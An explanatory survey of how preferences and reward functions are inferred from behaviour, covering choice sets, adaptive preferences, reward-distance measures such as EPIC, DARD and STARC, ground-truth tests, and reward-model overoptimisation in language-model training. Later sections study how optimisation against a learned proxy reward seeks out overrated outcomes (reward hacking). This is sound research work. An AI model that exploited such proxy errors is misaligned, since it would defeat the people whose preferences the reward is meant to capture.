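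*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) classifies errors of this kind by which options the observer wrongly adds or leaves out, and by whether the best option is among them. Some neither help nor harm on average, while others lead a robot to infer the opposite of what it should. Leaving out an option that the person had and rejected is often fairly harmless. Under the Boltzmann formula, how often Nora takes the road compared with the canal doesn't depend on whether the park is open. An observer who forgot about the park would learn nothing about it, but could still compare the other two routes correctly. Not knowing that the gate is locked does much more damage, because the observer then counts Nora's failure to do something impossible as evidence that she didn't want to do it.

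It is hard to list the routes a real traveller chose from. Tran and colleagues point out that a road network contains an enormous number of overlapping routes, and that analysts do not observe which ones a traveller considered. Analysts often generate a sample of routes instead. If they do not correct for how they drew the sample, their estimates can stay wrong no matter how many journeys they record.

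A person may also not know that an option is open. If Nora doesn't know that the park has a gate on her side, she will go round it however long the detour becomes, just as she would if she were banned. Her taking a long detour can therefore show that something other than a moderate dislike is keeping her out, but not what it is. Showing her a map would help, because it could change her route if she didn't know about the gate but wouldn't lift a ban.

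In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) worked out what choices reveal about someone who considers only some of her options. They assume that she picks the best option she notices, and that removing an option she hadn't noticed does not change which others she notices. Suppose she takes the road when the road, the canal path and the park are all open, but takes the park when only the canal path is closed. She is inconsistent by the usual standard of revealed preference, because she chose the road over the park the first time and the park over the road the second.

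Under Masatlioglu and colleagues' assumptions, closing the canal could have changed her choice only if she had noticed the canal. She noticed both the canal and the road and took the road, so she preferred the road. We can't tell whether she prefers the road to the park. She may like the park better but have overlooked it until a diversion sign pointed to the gate, or she may like the road better but have overlooked it once she saw the sign. The theory allows a firm conclusion from behaviour that looked irrational, but fewer conclusions than an observer could draw if they could assume she had noticed everything. If she always took the road whatever else was open, her choices would reveal nothing about her preferences under these assumptions.

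### Manners and sour grapes

People impose some constraints on themselves. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1993) describes a dinner guest who passes up an apple because it is the last one in the basket. If there had been two, she would have taken one. An observer who saw only the first choice would conclude that she prefers nothing to an apple. If the observer saw both choices, no fixed ranking of "an apple" and "nothing" would fit them, because adding a second apple reversed her choice. Her behaviour is still reasonable, because she likes apples but doesn't want to be greedy.

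The observer can describe her leaving the last apple as a preference by treating "the last apple" as a different thing from "an apple" and giving it a low reward. He can also describe it as a constraint by saying that she may not take the last one. Both descriptions fit, and both require him to know the manners at the table. If he could relabel options for any reason, he could make any behaviour look consistent and would learn nothing from it.

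Making it harder for the guest to refuse helps a little in telling a constraint from a preference. If she were faint with hunger, she would probably take the apple, so her rule against taking it is not strict. But that doesn't make the rule a taste. A host who wanted to please her would do better to bring out more apples than to take the basket away, but would need to know why she declined to realize this.

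Constraints can also change what people want. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses preferences that adapt to what is available, as when the fox in the fable cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Suppose the council lifts Nora's ban after twenty years, and by then she has come to find parks dull. She still goes round the park, and cuts through only when there are roadworks. By the price test, she mildly dislikes going through it, and a forecast based on that would be right for now. But she acquired the dislike because of the ban, and may lose it if she starts using the park.

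This matters most when an observer uses people's choices to decide what would be good for them. Sen argued that people who live in lasting deprivation may learn to want only what seems attainable, even though they lack much more. A government that inferred their preferences from their behaviour could conclude that they need very little. Offering them more and watching what they choose is a better test, but they may need time to get used to having the choice.

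Suppose a friend persuades Nora to walk through the park every day for a month, and she ends up loving it. As with Armstrong's agent and its switch, we can't tell from her behaviour whether the friend uncovered a preference that the ban had suppressed or created a new one.

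## Measuring how far an inferred reward function is from the true one

We cannot tell from Nora's behaviour whether her friend uncovered her love of the park or created it. But a researcher who builds a simulated agent writes its reward function and can compare it with the one an observer inferred, though it is not obvious how to measure the difference.

The simplest method is to compare the estimated rewards with the true ones, number by number. Suppose Maria again has the original bus route and a discount factor of 0.9. Two observers, Anna and Ben, have each estimated her rewards. Ben's estimate matches the reward table of her neighbour Joan, who hates going out of her front door and loves the bus stop.

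| Place and action | Maria's true reward | Ben's estimate | Anna's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, stay in | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Home, go out | 0 | −9 | 0 |
| Bus stop, wait | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Bus stop, turn back | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Café, stay | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |

The usual numerical distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, is 16.8 for Ben's estimate and 0.8 for Anna's, but Ben's estimate leads to the better policy. It differs from Maria's true rewards only by potential shaping, so the ranking of policies is the same under both, and the best policy is to go to the café. Under Anna's estimate, a trip to the café is worth 9.72 and staying in for good is worth 10, so the best policy is to stay in. By her true rewards, Maria then gets 10 when she could have had 16.2.

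Scale causes the same problem, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues point out in *STARC* (2023). Multiplying Maria's rewards by a thousand gives a function that is numerically very far from the original but changes none of her choices. Multiplying them by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two functions that are less than 0.005 apart but rank policies in opposite orders.

### Training an agent on the inferred reward

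Researchers usually train an agent on the inferred reward and score its behaviour by the true one, rather than comparing the two functions directly. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method. It works well here. The agent trained on Ben's estimate scores 16.2, and the one trained on Anna's scores 10, a regret of 6.2.

In larger problems, a low score may reflect a failure of training. An inferred reward function that rewards only reaching a distant goal may match exactly what the person wants, yet the agent may never happen to reach that goal. Training an agent also takes a lot of compute. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) avoids it for that reason and instead checks how well a learned reward function ranks recorded trajectories.

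A high score can also be misleading. Gleave and colleagues used adversarial IRL to learn two reward functions for a simulated maze. The policies trained alongside these rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, close to the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true reward. New agents trained from scratch on the finished rewards scored −27 and −31. The rewards were apparently reasonable along the paths the original policies took, but not along the paths the new agents tried.

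The score also comes from a single environment. Ben's estimate passes the test on the old route. But once the bus comes to the door and goes straight to the café, following his estimate keeps Maria at home, which leaves her 8 worse off. Anna's estimate failed the original test, but on the new route it correctly sends Maria out, because the café is no longer two steps away.

### Comparing the functions directly

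Direct measures need no training. They remove the differences between the two reward functions that don't affect choices, then calculate the distance between the resulting functions. The calculation below uses one of the STARC (standardised reward comparison) measures that Skalse and colleagues introduced.

The calculation begins by removing shaping. The researcher picks any policy $\pi$, uses the same one for every reward function, and works out what each action gains or loses compared with following it:

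$$c(R)(s,a) = R(s,a) - V^\pi(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s')$$

Let $\pi$ be the policy of staying in when at home, turning back when at the stop and staying in the café. Under Maria's true rewards, this policy is worth 10 from home, 9 from the stop and 20 from the café. Going out once and then returning to the policy gains $0 - 10 + 0.9 \times 9 = -1.9$. Waiting for the bus gains $0 - 9 + 0.9 \times 20 = 9$. The other three actions belong to the policy, so they gain nothing, and Maria's table reduces to the pair $(-1.9,\ 9)$.

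The stop is worth 19 by Ben's estimate. Going out gains $-9 - 10 + 17.1 = -1.9$ and waiting gains $10 - 19 + 18 = 9$, the same pair as Maria's. The extra 10 he assigns to the stop also raises the value of being there by 10, so it cancels. The café is worth 12 by Anna's estimate, and the pair is $(-1.9,\ 1.8)$. The sum over $s'$ also averages out any reward moved between the possible outcomes of one action.

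The next step removes scale by dividing each pair by its length. Maria's pair has length 9.20 and becomes $(-0.21,\ 0.98)$. Ben's becomes the same pair. Anna's has length 2.62 and becomes $(-0.73,\ 0.69)$.

The last step takes half the straight-line distance between the results, so that answers run from 0 to 1. Ben's estimate is at distance 0 from the truth. Anna's is at

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{0.52^2 + 0.29^2} \approx 0.30$$

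Drawn as arrows, Anna's pair points about 35 degrees away from Maria's. Opposite arrows would give a distance of 1.

### EPIC and DARD

Gleave and colleagues had earlier proposed a measure called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which they believe was the first to evaluate reward functions numerically without training a policy. It removes shaping without using the transition dynamics, by replacing each reward with

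$$R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\, m(s') - \gamma\, \bar m$$

Here $m(s)$ is the average reward for acting in situation $s$, with the action and the next situation drawn independently at random, and $\bar m$ is the average of $m$ over all situations. If shaping adds 10 to the reward for every action in one situation, it also adds 10 to $m$ there, so subtracting $m(s)$ cancels it. The third term cancels the shaping that depends on the situation the agent reaches, and the last term is a constant. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted functions over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. This is 0 for a perfect positive correlation, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation.

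With equal weight on each place and two actions at each (the café's single action counts twice), the EPIC distance from the true reward function is 0.16 for Anna's estimate and 0.71 for Ben's, which makes Ben's no closer than an unrelated function. Ben's distance is this large because EPIC also includes transitions that were impossible on the old route, such as going out and arriving straight at the café. He attached the −9 to going out, wherever it leads, and nothing offsets it on such a transition. If he had attached it to arriving at the stop, his distance would have been 0.

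Gleave and colleagues prove that EPIC limits the regret from following the best policy for the wrong function. The limit is

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

where $\lVert R \rVert_2$ is the overall size of the true rewards. $K$ is large if either function's best policy makes transitions that are rare in the chosen set. The bound holds under any transition dynamics, but it is very loose. For Anna's estimate it permits a loss of more than 100, when Maria's best and worst policies differ by only 16.2.

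EPIC predicted success in the maze much better than this bound suggests. Agents trained on two reward functions at distances of 0.04 and 0.07 did about as well as one trained on the true reward, while agents trained on the two from adversarial IRL, at 0.57 and 0.78, did very badly. The pattern held in a second maze with the wall moved. But *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found no such relation for reward functions that language models wrote for simulated robots. The correlation between EPIC distance and the trained robots' scores was −0.08 on one group of tasks and +0.08 on another. These distances averaged between about 0.2 and 0.45, a narrower range than in the maze. Among moderately accurate rewards, how easily an agent can learn from a reward probably matters more than how close that reward is to the true one.

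Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object to EPIC's use of impossible transitions. A neural network that learns rewards for a home robot has no training data in which the robot teleports across a room, so the reward it gives for teleporting is arbitrary. They tested a reward function that was correct, apart from shaping, for every possible move in a simulated game and random for impossible moves. EPIC gave a distance of 0.64 between this function and the true one, although agents trained on this function did very well. Their alternative, DARD (dynamics-aware reward distance), uses a model of the environment to sample the next situations it averages over, and gave a distance of 0.

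With a simulated robot arm, EPIC ranked two learned rewards in the wrong order. Their EPIC distances from the true reward were 0.18 and 0.17, but agents trained on them scored 82 and 33 respectively. Their DARD distances were 0.05 and 0.06, which is the right order, but the gap is too small to show how much worse the second reward was. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD is sensitive to noise where neighbouring moves earn nearly the same reward, as when a robot moves in tiny steps towards a goal. DARD assumes that the environment will stay much the same.

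### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues ask what a distance ought to guarantee. They call a measure *sound* if a small distance ensures a small regret. More exactly, suppose someone switches from policy $\pi_1$ to policy $\pi_2$ because the inferred function $R_2$ rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly. If $J_1(\pi)$ is the value of a policy by the true function $R_1$, the loss must satisfy

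$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right) d(R_1, R_2)$$

for some constant $U$ that is the same for all reward functions. The bracket measures what is at stake, the gap between the best and worst policies. For Maria it is 16.2, so Anna's estimate, at a distance of 0.30, costs her 38 per cent of it.

A measure is *complete* if a large distance ensures that some switch of this kind causes a large loss. Soundness keeps researchers from trusting a dangerous reward function, and completeness keeps them from rejecting a harmless one.

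Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC measure is sound and complete, so two reward functions are at distance 0 exactly when they rank all policies the same way. Any other measure with both properties must agree with STARC up to a bounded factor. The soundness guarantee covers every switch to a policy that scores at least as high under the inferred function, which is useful because trained agents seldom reach the best policy.

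They also prove that EPIC is not sound. Suppose a bus has a free seat half the time and staying off it is worth 0. One reward function gives 101 for sitting and −99 for standing, and another gives 99 and −101. Boarding is worth 1 on average under the first and −1 under the second, so it is the better choice only under the first. But EPIC doesn't average over outcomes, and it assigns the two functions a small distance because they correlate almost perfectly, with both giving about 100 for sitting and −100 for standing. This does not contradict Gleave and colleagues' bound, which measures regret relative to the size of the rewards, about 100 here, while the wrong choice loses only 1 on average. STARC averages over the outcomes first and assigns the two functions the maximum distance.

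EPIC is not complete either, because some pairs of reward functions have a positive EPIC distance but rank policies identically in every environment. Gleave and colleagues had already said that EPIC gives no lower bound on regret, and that no measure could do so for arbitrary environments, since regret is zero in an environment where actions make no difference. They wanted a measure that would work in unseen environments, while Skalse and colleagues wanted an exact one for a known environment.

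Wulfe and colleagues proved no regret bound for DARD. Skalse and colleagues show that DARD is not always complete, because one term of its formula can still involve impossible transitions. In their example, the agent moves through three states in a fixed loop whatever action it takes. Two reward functions that agree on every possible transition there can still be a positive DARD distance apart.

Skalse and colleagues compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the matching version of STARC. Computing lengths and distances differently lowered the correlation for EPIC's version from 0.778 to 0.052. In a robot-arm task too large for an exact calculation, they estimated STARC from samples, on a scale from 0 to 2. A shaped copy of the true reward should have scored 0 but scored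 0.90, and a random reward scored 1.38. The estimates ranked the candidates correctly, but a researcher could not have told from the 0.90 that the shaped copy was a perfect match.

### A guarantee for one environment

STARC uses the transition dynamics and the discount factor, so its guarantee holds only for that environment and discount factor. Suppose the bus now comes to the door, so that nobody visits the stop and the only choice is whether to leave home. Compared with staying in, going out gains 8 by Maria's true rewards, −1 by Ben's estimate and 0.8 by Anna's. Dividing each number by its absolute value gives 1, −1 and 1. Ben's estimate is now as far from the true rewards as possible, and Anna's is at distance zero.

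| | Ben's estimate | Anna's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical distance | 16.8 | 0.8 |
| EPIC distance | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| STARC distance, old route | 0 | 0.30 |
| Maria's loss, old route | 0 | 6.2 |
| STARC distance, new route | 1 | 0 |
| Maria's loss, new route | 8 | 0 |

Skalse and Abate prove that, for some pairs of reward functions, even the slightest change in the dynamics or the discount factor can move the distance from 0 to 1. Skalse and colleagues reply that a researcher can calculate the distance for the environment where the reward function will be used, which works if he knows what that environment will be. Without that knowledge, he could at least have used EPIC to spot the risk in Ben's estimate, though its low figure for Anna's would have falsely reassured him on the old route.

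### Why a small error on the data can be costly

Researchers often measure only a learned reward function's average error on data similar to its training data. But an agent that maximises the function will seek out whatever the function scores too highly, including things that are rare in that data.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage to show this. It matches the true reward everywhere in the maze except near one spot, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. Agents moving at random seldom reached that spot, and experts hardly ever did. The EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.017 on the random agents' moves and 0.00005 on the experts' moves. Yet an agent trained on Mirage scored −30, as badly as those trained on the worst learned rewards. The distance revealed the problem only when measured on a mixture of random and expert moves,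 where it was 0.40.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give a bound that explains such cases. They study language models trained on a reward learned from people's preferences, but the reasoning is general. Let $P_\pi$ be how often each situation and action occur under a policy $\pi$, and $P_{\text{train}}$ how often they occur in the training data. The gap between the policy's estimated average reward and its true one is at most

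$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\left[\left(\frac{P_\pi}{P_{\text{train}}}\right)^2\right]} \times \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\left[(\hat R - R)^2\right]}$$

The first factor, the *coverage coefficient*, is 1 if the policy's behaviour matches the data and grows as the policy does more of what is rare in the data. The second factor is the training error.

Suppose an observer has learned how much a person enjoys different evenings, on a scale from 0 to 1. One evening in a hundred in his data was at a casino, which he rates at 1 although its true value is 0. His other ratings are exact, so his mean squared error is only 0.01. A robot that maximises his ratings will send her to the casino every night, and each time she will lose the 0.8 she would have got from the best other evening. Casino evenings are then a hundred times as common as in the data, so the coverage coefficient is 10. Multiplying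 this by the root of the mean squared error, 0.1, gives 1, which is exactly how much he overrates the robot's plan.

If only one evening in ten thousand had been at the casino, the mean squared error would be 0.0001, but the coefficient would be 100 and the robot would do just as badly. A lower training error therefore doesn't guarantee that the robot will do better unless the data cover what it will do. If every kind of evening made up at least a tenth of the data, the coefficient could not exceed 3.2. With a mean squared error of 0.0001, the observer would then misjudge any plan by at most 0.032. The regret could be at most twice that, since the observer might overrate the robot's plan and underrate the best one. The bound would not apply if the data contained no casino evenings.

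Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that collecting more data may not help. They assume that people compare options by the Boltzmann formula and that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. With more comparisons, the estimated weights approach the true ones, if each error is counted in proportion to how well the data test it. But for any number of comparisons, there are problems in which the policy that maximises the estimated reward earns, on average, at least 0.1 less true reward than the best policy. This happens because an option that people rarely compared can get too high an estimate by chance, and the policy then picks it. Researchers had already seen the true reward rise and then fall as a system trained on an estimated reward.

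The coverage of the test data also matters in practice. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared ways of predicting which learned reward would train the better language model. Accuracy on a standard benchmark predicted this much less well than accuracy on examples from the data used to train the language model.

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is *pessimism*, which means lowering the estimated reward of options that appear rarely in the data. If the data cover the right options, the loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that maximising the plain estimate requires good data on every policy, while a pessimistic method needs good data only on the policy it is meant to match. A pessimistic robot would lower its estimate for the casino because it had seen so few evenings there,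 and would choose the evening worth 0.8, even for someone who really did love the casino.

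## Checks where the true preferences are known by design

Every measure in the last section compares an inferred reward function with the true one, so the researcher has to know the true one. A researcher can write it into a simulated agent, pay people to pursue it, watch people play a game with a known aim, or use a large model's judgements in place of people's. Each of these methods provides a *ground truth*, meaning preferences the researcher knows without relying on the inference being checked.

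### Testing a method on its own assumptions

Simulated agents are the easiest option. The researcher writes a reward function, computes how an agent with that function would act, gives the record of its actions to an IRL method and compares the inferred reward function with the original. Computing the actions requires a behavioural model. If the researcher uses the one that the method assumes, which is the obvious choice, the test can't reveal whether that assumption is wrong.

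Such a test can miss the errors a method would make about Helen, who keeps walking to the café on the day it is shut. Suppose a researcher simulates her with the Boltzmann formula and a perfect memory, then applies a method that assumes both. The estimated rewards will approach the true ones with more simulated Mondays, although the same method goes badly wrong about a Helen who forgets what day it is. A paper that reported only this simulation could show the errors shrinking, but this would be no evidence that the method works on the real Helen.

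Such a simulation can still expose mistakes in the program and show how many records the method needs when its assumptions hold, as GenPQR's simulations did. To test the assumptions themselves, a researcher has to generate behaviour in some other way, as simulated studies of bias do. This shows how much a particular departure from the model worsens the inference, but only if the researcher has thought to simulate that departure.

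Many researchers use a demonstrator trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward. Such an agent doesn't follow the assumed formula exactly, but it resembles the learner studying it much more than a person does. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of this difference in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* They trained more than 500,000 agents to compare design choices in adversarial imitation, the family of methods that includes adversarial IRL. For two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated five-fingered hand, they had demonstrations from both trained agents and human operators.

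The best design depended on whether the demonstrations came from trained agents or from people. One design choice was the formula for the learner's reward. If $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step came from the demonstrator, adversarial IRL uses $\ln D - \ln(1-D)$, while generative adversarial imitation learning uses $-\ln(1-D)$. The adversarial IRL formula did best with trained agents' demonstrations, and the imitation learning formula did best with people's. When $D$ falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the adversarial IRL reward falls from −4.6 to −9.2, and it has no lower limit. The imitation learning reward falls only from 0.01 to 0.0001.

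Orsini and colleagues suspect that the unlimited penalty does harm when the learner can't match the person exactly. The learner couldn't do so in these tasks because people stopped when they thought they had finished, while it had to continue for 200 steps. People also pause to think, so the most common action just before an important movement may be to do nothing. Showing the discriminator the demonstrator's actions as well as the situations usually helped when the demonstrator was a trained agent, but hurt when it was a person.

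This evidence comes from two tasks and concerns the quality of the imitation, not of an inferred reward function. But it gives a reason to distrust any ranking of methods based on machine-made demonstrations. Simulated tests are still common. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *SD2AIL*, even use a generative model to produce extra demonstrations, and report that a simulated hopping robot scored 3,441, beating the previous best method by 89. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present a method for inferring how heavily different people weigh different moral values, and evaluate it on a simulated firefighting scenario and simulated route choices. It is unclear how well either method would work with human demonstrators.

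### The robot that loses two legs

A simulation is a harder test of an inferred reward if the researcher changes the environment after the inference. Fu and colleagues did this in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They trained a simulated four-legged robot to run forwards and inferred a reward function from its behaviour. Then they shrank and disabled the robot's two front legs and trained a new policy on the inferred reward. The table compares the new policy's score under the true reward with the scores of the alternatives.

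| What controlled the damaged robot | Mean score over five runs |
|---|---|
| A new policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| A new policy trained on the reward from adversarial IRL | 130.3 |
| A new policy trained on the reward from an adversarial form of guided cost learning | −43.4 |
| The old behaviour, copied by generative adversarial imitation learning | −58.8 |

On a standard test with an undamaged robot, the copied policy scored 1,359 and adversarial IRL 1,239, against 1,538 for the expert. The two methods did about equally well, but Fu and colleagues compare such tests to testing on the training set. On the damaged robot, the copied policy didn't move forwards at all, because it had learned to run on four legs. The robot trained on the inferred reward turned to face its direction of travel and crawled on its hind legs, which nobody had demonstrated. This is good evidence that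 the inferred reward captured something about the goal as well as the old movements.

It didn't capture everything, or at least not in a usable form. The new policy reached only 41 per cent of the score that the true reward made possible. As with any score of this kind, part of the shortfall may be due to poor training.

Fu and colleagues also helped the method in the successful version by allowing the reward to depend only on the situation and not on the action. This restriction made a large difference in a smaller experiment, which used randomly generated environments with 16 situations and four actions. The agent earned 1 for acting in one particular situation and nothing elsewhere. With the restriction, the method recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on it was optimal after the transition dynamics changed. Without the restriction, the method found a reward distorted by potential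 shaping, and a policy trained on that reward did only slightly better than random behaviour under the new dynamics. The researchers knew that the restriction was right because they had written the reward. A simulated agent's preferences can therefore fit a method's assumptions, just as its way of choosing can, and testing in a changed environment does not guard against either.

### Paying people to want something

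People don't choose by a formula that a researcher has picked, so a test on people avoids the trap, as long as the researcher knows what they want. In the 1970s the economist Vernon Smith described a way to arrange this, called *induced value*. Suppose the participants in an experiment trade an imaginary good. The experimenter promises one buyer £5 for every unit she acquires, so if she pays £3 for a unit she keeps £2. The good has no other use, so she should be willing to pay up to £5 for each unit, whatever her character and tastes.

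An experimenter can use payments to set a participant's preferences only if the participant prefers more money to less, her payment depends on what she does, and the money outweighs her other reasons for acting, such as boredom or a wish to please the experimenter. Experimenters usually tell each participant only about her own payments, because someone who knows what the others earn may act out of envy or fairness.

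To check an IRL method, the experimenter would keep the payments secret from the observer and ask him to infer them. Suppose the experimenter pays a volunteer £2 more for an evening at café A than for one at café B, and she goes to A 80 per cent of the time. An observer who takes her noise scale to be £1 will infer that A is worth £1.39 more to her than B. This estimate is 61 pence below the experimenter's ground truth of £2.

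Now the experimenter swaps the payments, and she goes to A only 7 per cent of the time. The logarithm of her odds of choosing A has fallen from 1.39 to −2.59, a change of about 4, while the difference in pay has changed by £4. Her noise scale is therefore about £1, as the observer assumed. The midpoint of the two logarithms is −0.60, so with equal pay she would prefer B by about 60 pence, perhaps because it has better chairs. Under the original payments, A was therefore worth about £1.40 more to her, as the observer inferred. The experimenter's figure of £2 was wrong because it left out her own taste for B.

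This example shows an advantage of paying people as well as a danger. We can't infer the noise scale from choices alone, but we can from choices under two known payments if the noise stays constant and each extra pound is worth the same to her. That second assumption fails for many people once chance is involved. For example, someone who wants more money may still take £5 for certain over an even chance of £12, which is worth £6 on average. Experimenters can reduce this problem by paying in lottery tickets for a single prize. There are then only two outcomes, so a consistent chooser who prefers winning to losing should try to collect as many tickets as she can.

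A researcher can also state a goal and trust people to adopt it. Hong and colleagues did this with ten people playing a lunar landing game. They had placed the landing pad themselves, so they could score the observer's answer. Their results with these players are stronger evidence than their simulations because nobody had programmed the players' errors. But the observer only had to infer the pad's position.

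People may not pursue exactly the goal they are given, even when it is simple. In the door task that Orsini and colleagues studied, the score is highest when the door is fully open, but the person could stop slightly earlier, presumably because the door looked open enough. An observer who correctly inferred that people wanted the door open enough would be marked down.

When payment or instruction fixes what people want, their mistakes must come from what they believe or how they choose. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study by Mu and colleagues that traces poor decisions in laboratory experiments to beliefs that differed from those the rules of probability imply. An observer who knows the reward can therefore use behaviour to infer beliefs instead of preferences.

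### Tennis players who want to win

In professional sport, the players' aim is known without an experimenter having to set it, and the prizes are larger than a university can afford. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) assume that the server gets a reward of 1 for winning the service game and 0 for losing it. As with the lottery tickets, there are only two outcomes, so the server's attitude to risk doesn't affect his choices. He can serve to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. The researchers infer his beliefs about how likely each serve is to land in, and how likely he is to win the point if it does.

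They estimate these probabilities in two ways, using about 16,000 serves from ten combinations of server and receiver, all leading men. For one estimate, they use only the results of the serves. For the other, they also use the server's choices, and look for the beliefs that would make those choices the best available. Suppose a server wins 70 per cent of points when he serves left and 60 per cent when he serves right, yet serves equally often to each side. If he knew the odds, he would serve left more often, at least until the receiver noticed. Under the model, his even split implies that he thinks both sides are equally good.

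When Anderson and colleagues assumed that servers plan ahead for the whole game, the inferred beliefs were generally too pessimistic. Nadal won 79 per cent of his recorded service games against Federer, but the beliefs that would justify his choices imply that he would win only 64 per cent. The whole-game model fitted best for one of the ten combinations, while a model in which servers consider only the current point fitted best for four. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the players fall short mainly because they misjudge the odds, not because they are unable to find the best serve given their beliefs.

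They estimate that these misjudgements have a very large effect on results. In their calculation, Nadal could have raised his share of service games won against Djokovic from 71 to 91.5 per cent by changing only the direction of his serves, provided that Djokovic didn't adapt. The gain is this large partly because the scoring system magnifies small advantages. Winning 55 per cent of points on serve instead of 50 per cent raises a player's share of service games won from 50 to 62.3 per cent.

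There are reasons to doubt such a large gain. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, examined nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates closely match game theory's prediction that a server in equilibrium wins equally often in every direction. Anderson and colleagues think they found larger differences mainly because they let each result depend on the directions of earlier serves, an effect they call muscle memory. When they left it out, they rejected equal chances of winning a point for only two of the ten combinations. But they also found that muscle memory had a significant effect on results for only two combinations. They suggest that receivers may cancel the effect by changing position, but if so, it can't make one direction much better than another.

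A strategy chosen for looking best on noisy estimates will also tend to look better than it is, for the same reason that an agent trained on an inferred reward seeks out outcomes with rewards that are set too high. Anderson and colleagues check for this by recalculating the gains with randomly altered odds. But they centre the alterations on their original estimates, so the check can't remove an error those estimates share.

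Knowing the server's goal doesn't separate false beliefs from poor choices either. The model assumes that he does what is best by his own beliefs, apart from small random slips. If he knows the odds but varies his serve out of habit, enjoys hitting aces or wants to spare a sore shoulder, the model will wrongly infer that he has false beliefs. It helps to ask players where they are aiming, because a match record shows only where the ball landed. *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026) studies college players in an experiment and compares their stated aims with their realised aims and with the aims that would maximise their chance of winning the point.

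The tennis study checks beliefs, but the same records could test a method that infers preferences. The server sends half his serves to the weaker side. An observer who assumed that the server knew the odds would conclude that he likes serving there enough to give up a tenth of those points. Since we are fairly sure that professionals would rather win, we could recognise this as a mistake. Nobody would notice the same mistake about how someone spends her evenings, because her true preferences are unknown.

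### A model that stands in for people

Companies that train language models with human feedback ask people to compare pairs of answers. A *reward model* learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and the company then trains the language model to score highly on it. To find out whether the answers are really improving, the company would have to keep asking people, which is expensive.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true preferences. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised answers against one of the smaller models and tracked the scores the 6-billion-parameter model gave them.

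The simplest way to optimise is to generate $n$ answers and keep the one that the copy scores highest. The more answers there are to pick from, the further the chosen ones move from what the language model would ordinarily write. Gao and colleagues measured this distance, $d$, by the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and found that the true score $R$ follows a simple curve:

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

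Here $\alpha$ measures how much selection helps at first, and $\beta$ how strongly it hurts later. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, using the copy's scores to pick the best of about 1,400 answers would raise the true score by 1.25, but picking the best of 60,000 would raise it by only 1.16. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve using results for $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning against the copy also made the true score rise and then fall, along a slightly different curve.

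Random errors in the copy don't explain the fall. Suppose that the copy's score is the true score plus independent noise, and that the true score and the noise follow the same bell curve, centred on 0. An answer that scores 2 on the copy then has a true score of 1 on average, and an answer that scores 4 has a true score of 2, so a higher score on the copy still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any that the copy had learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the copy may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length has stopped helping.

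Larger copies did better, and so did copies with more data, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons they hardly beat guessing. All these models belong to the GPT-3 generation, which is now very old. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a stand-in of 70 billion parameters, copies of up to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They asked how far the true score can rise before optimisation stops helping, and how this peak depends on the amount of data. In a simplified model, they prove that the gain $\Delta$ obeys

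$$\Delta \le s\,\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $s$ is the spread of true scores among possible answers, $K$ is the permitted Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original language model, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the chance that any given answer is relevant to the question at hand. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Someone who optimises harder without collecting more comparisons soon gains nothing, and so does someone who collects more comparisons without optimising harder.

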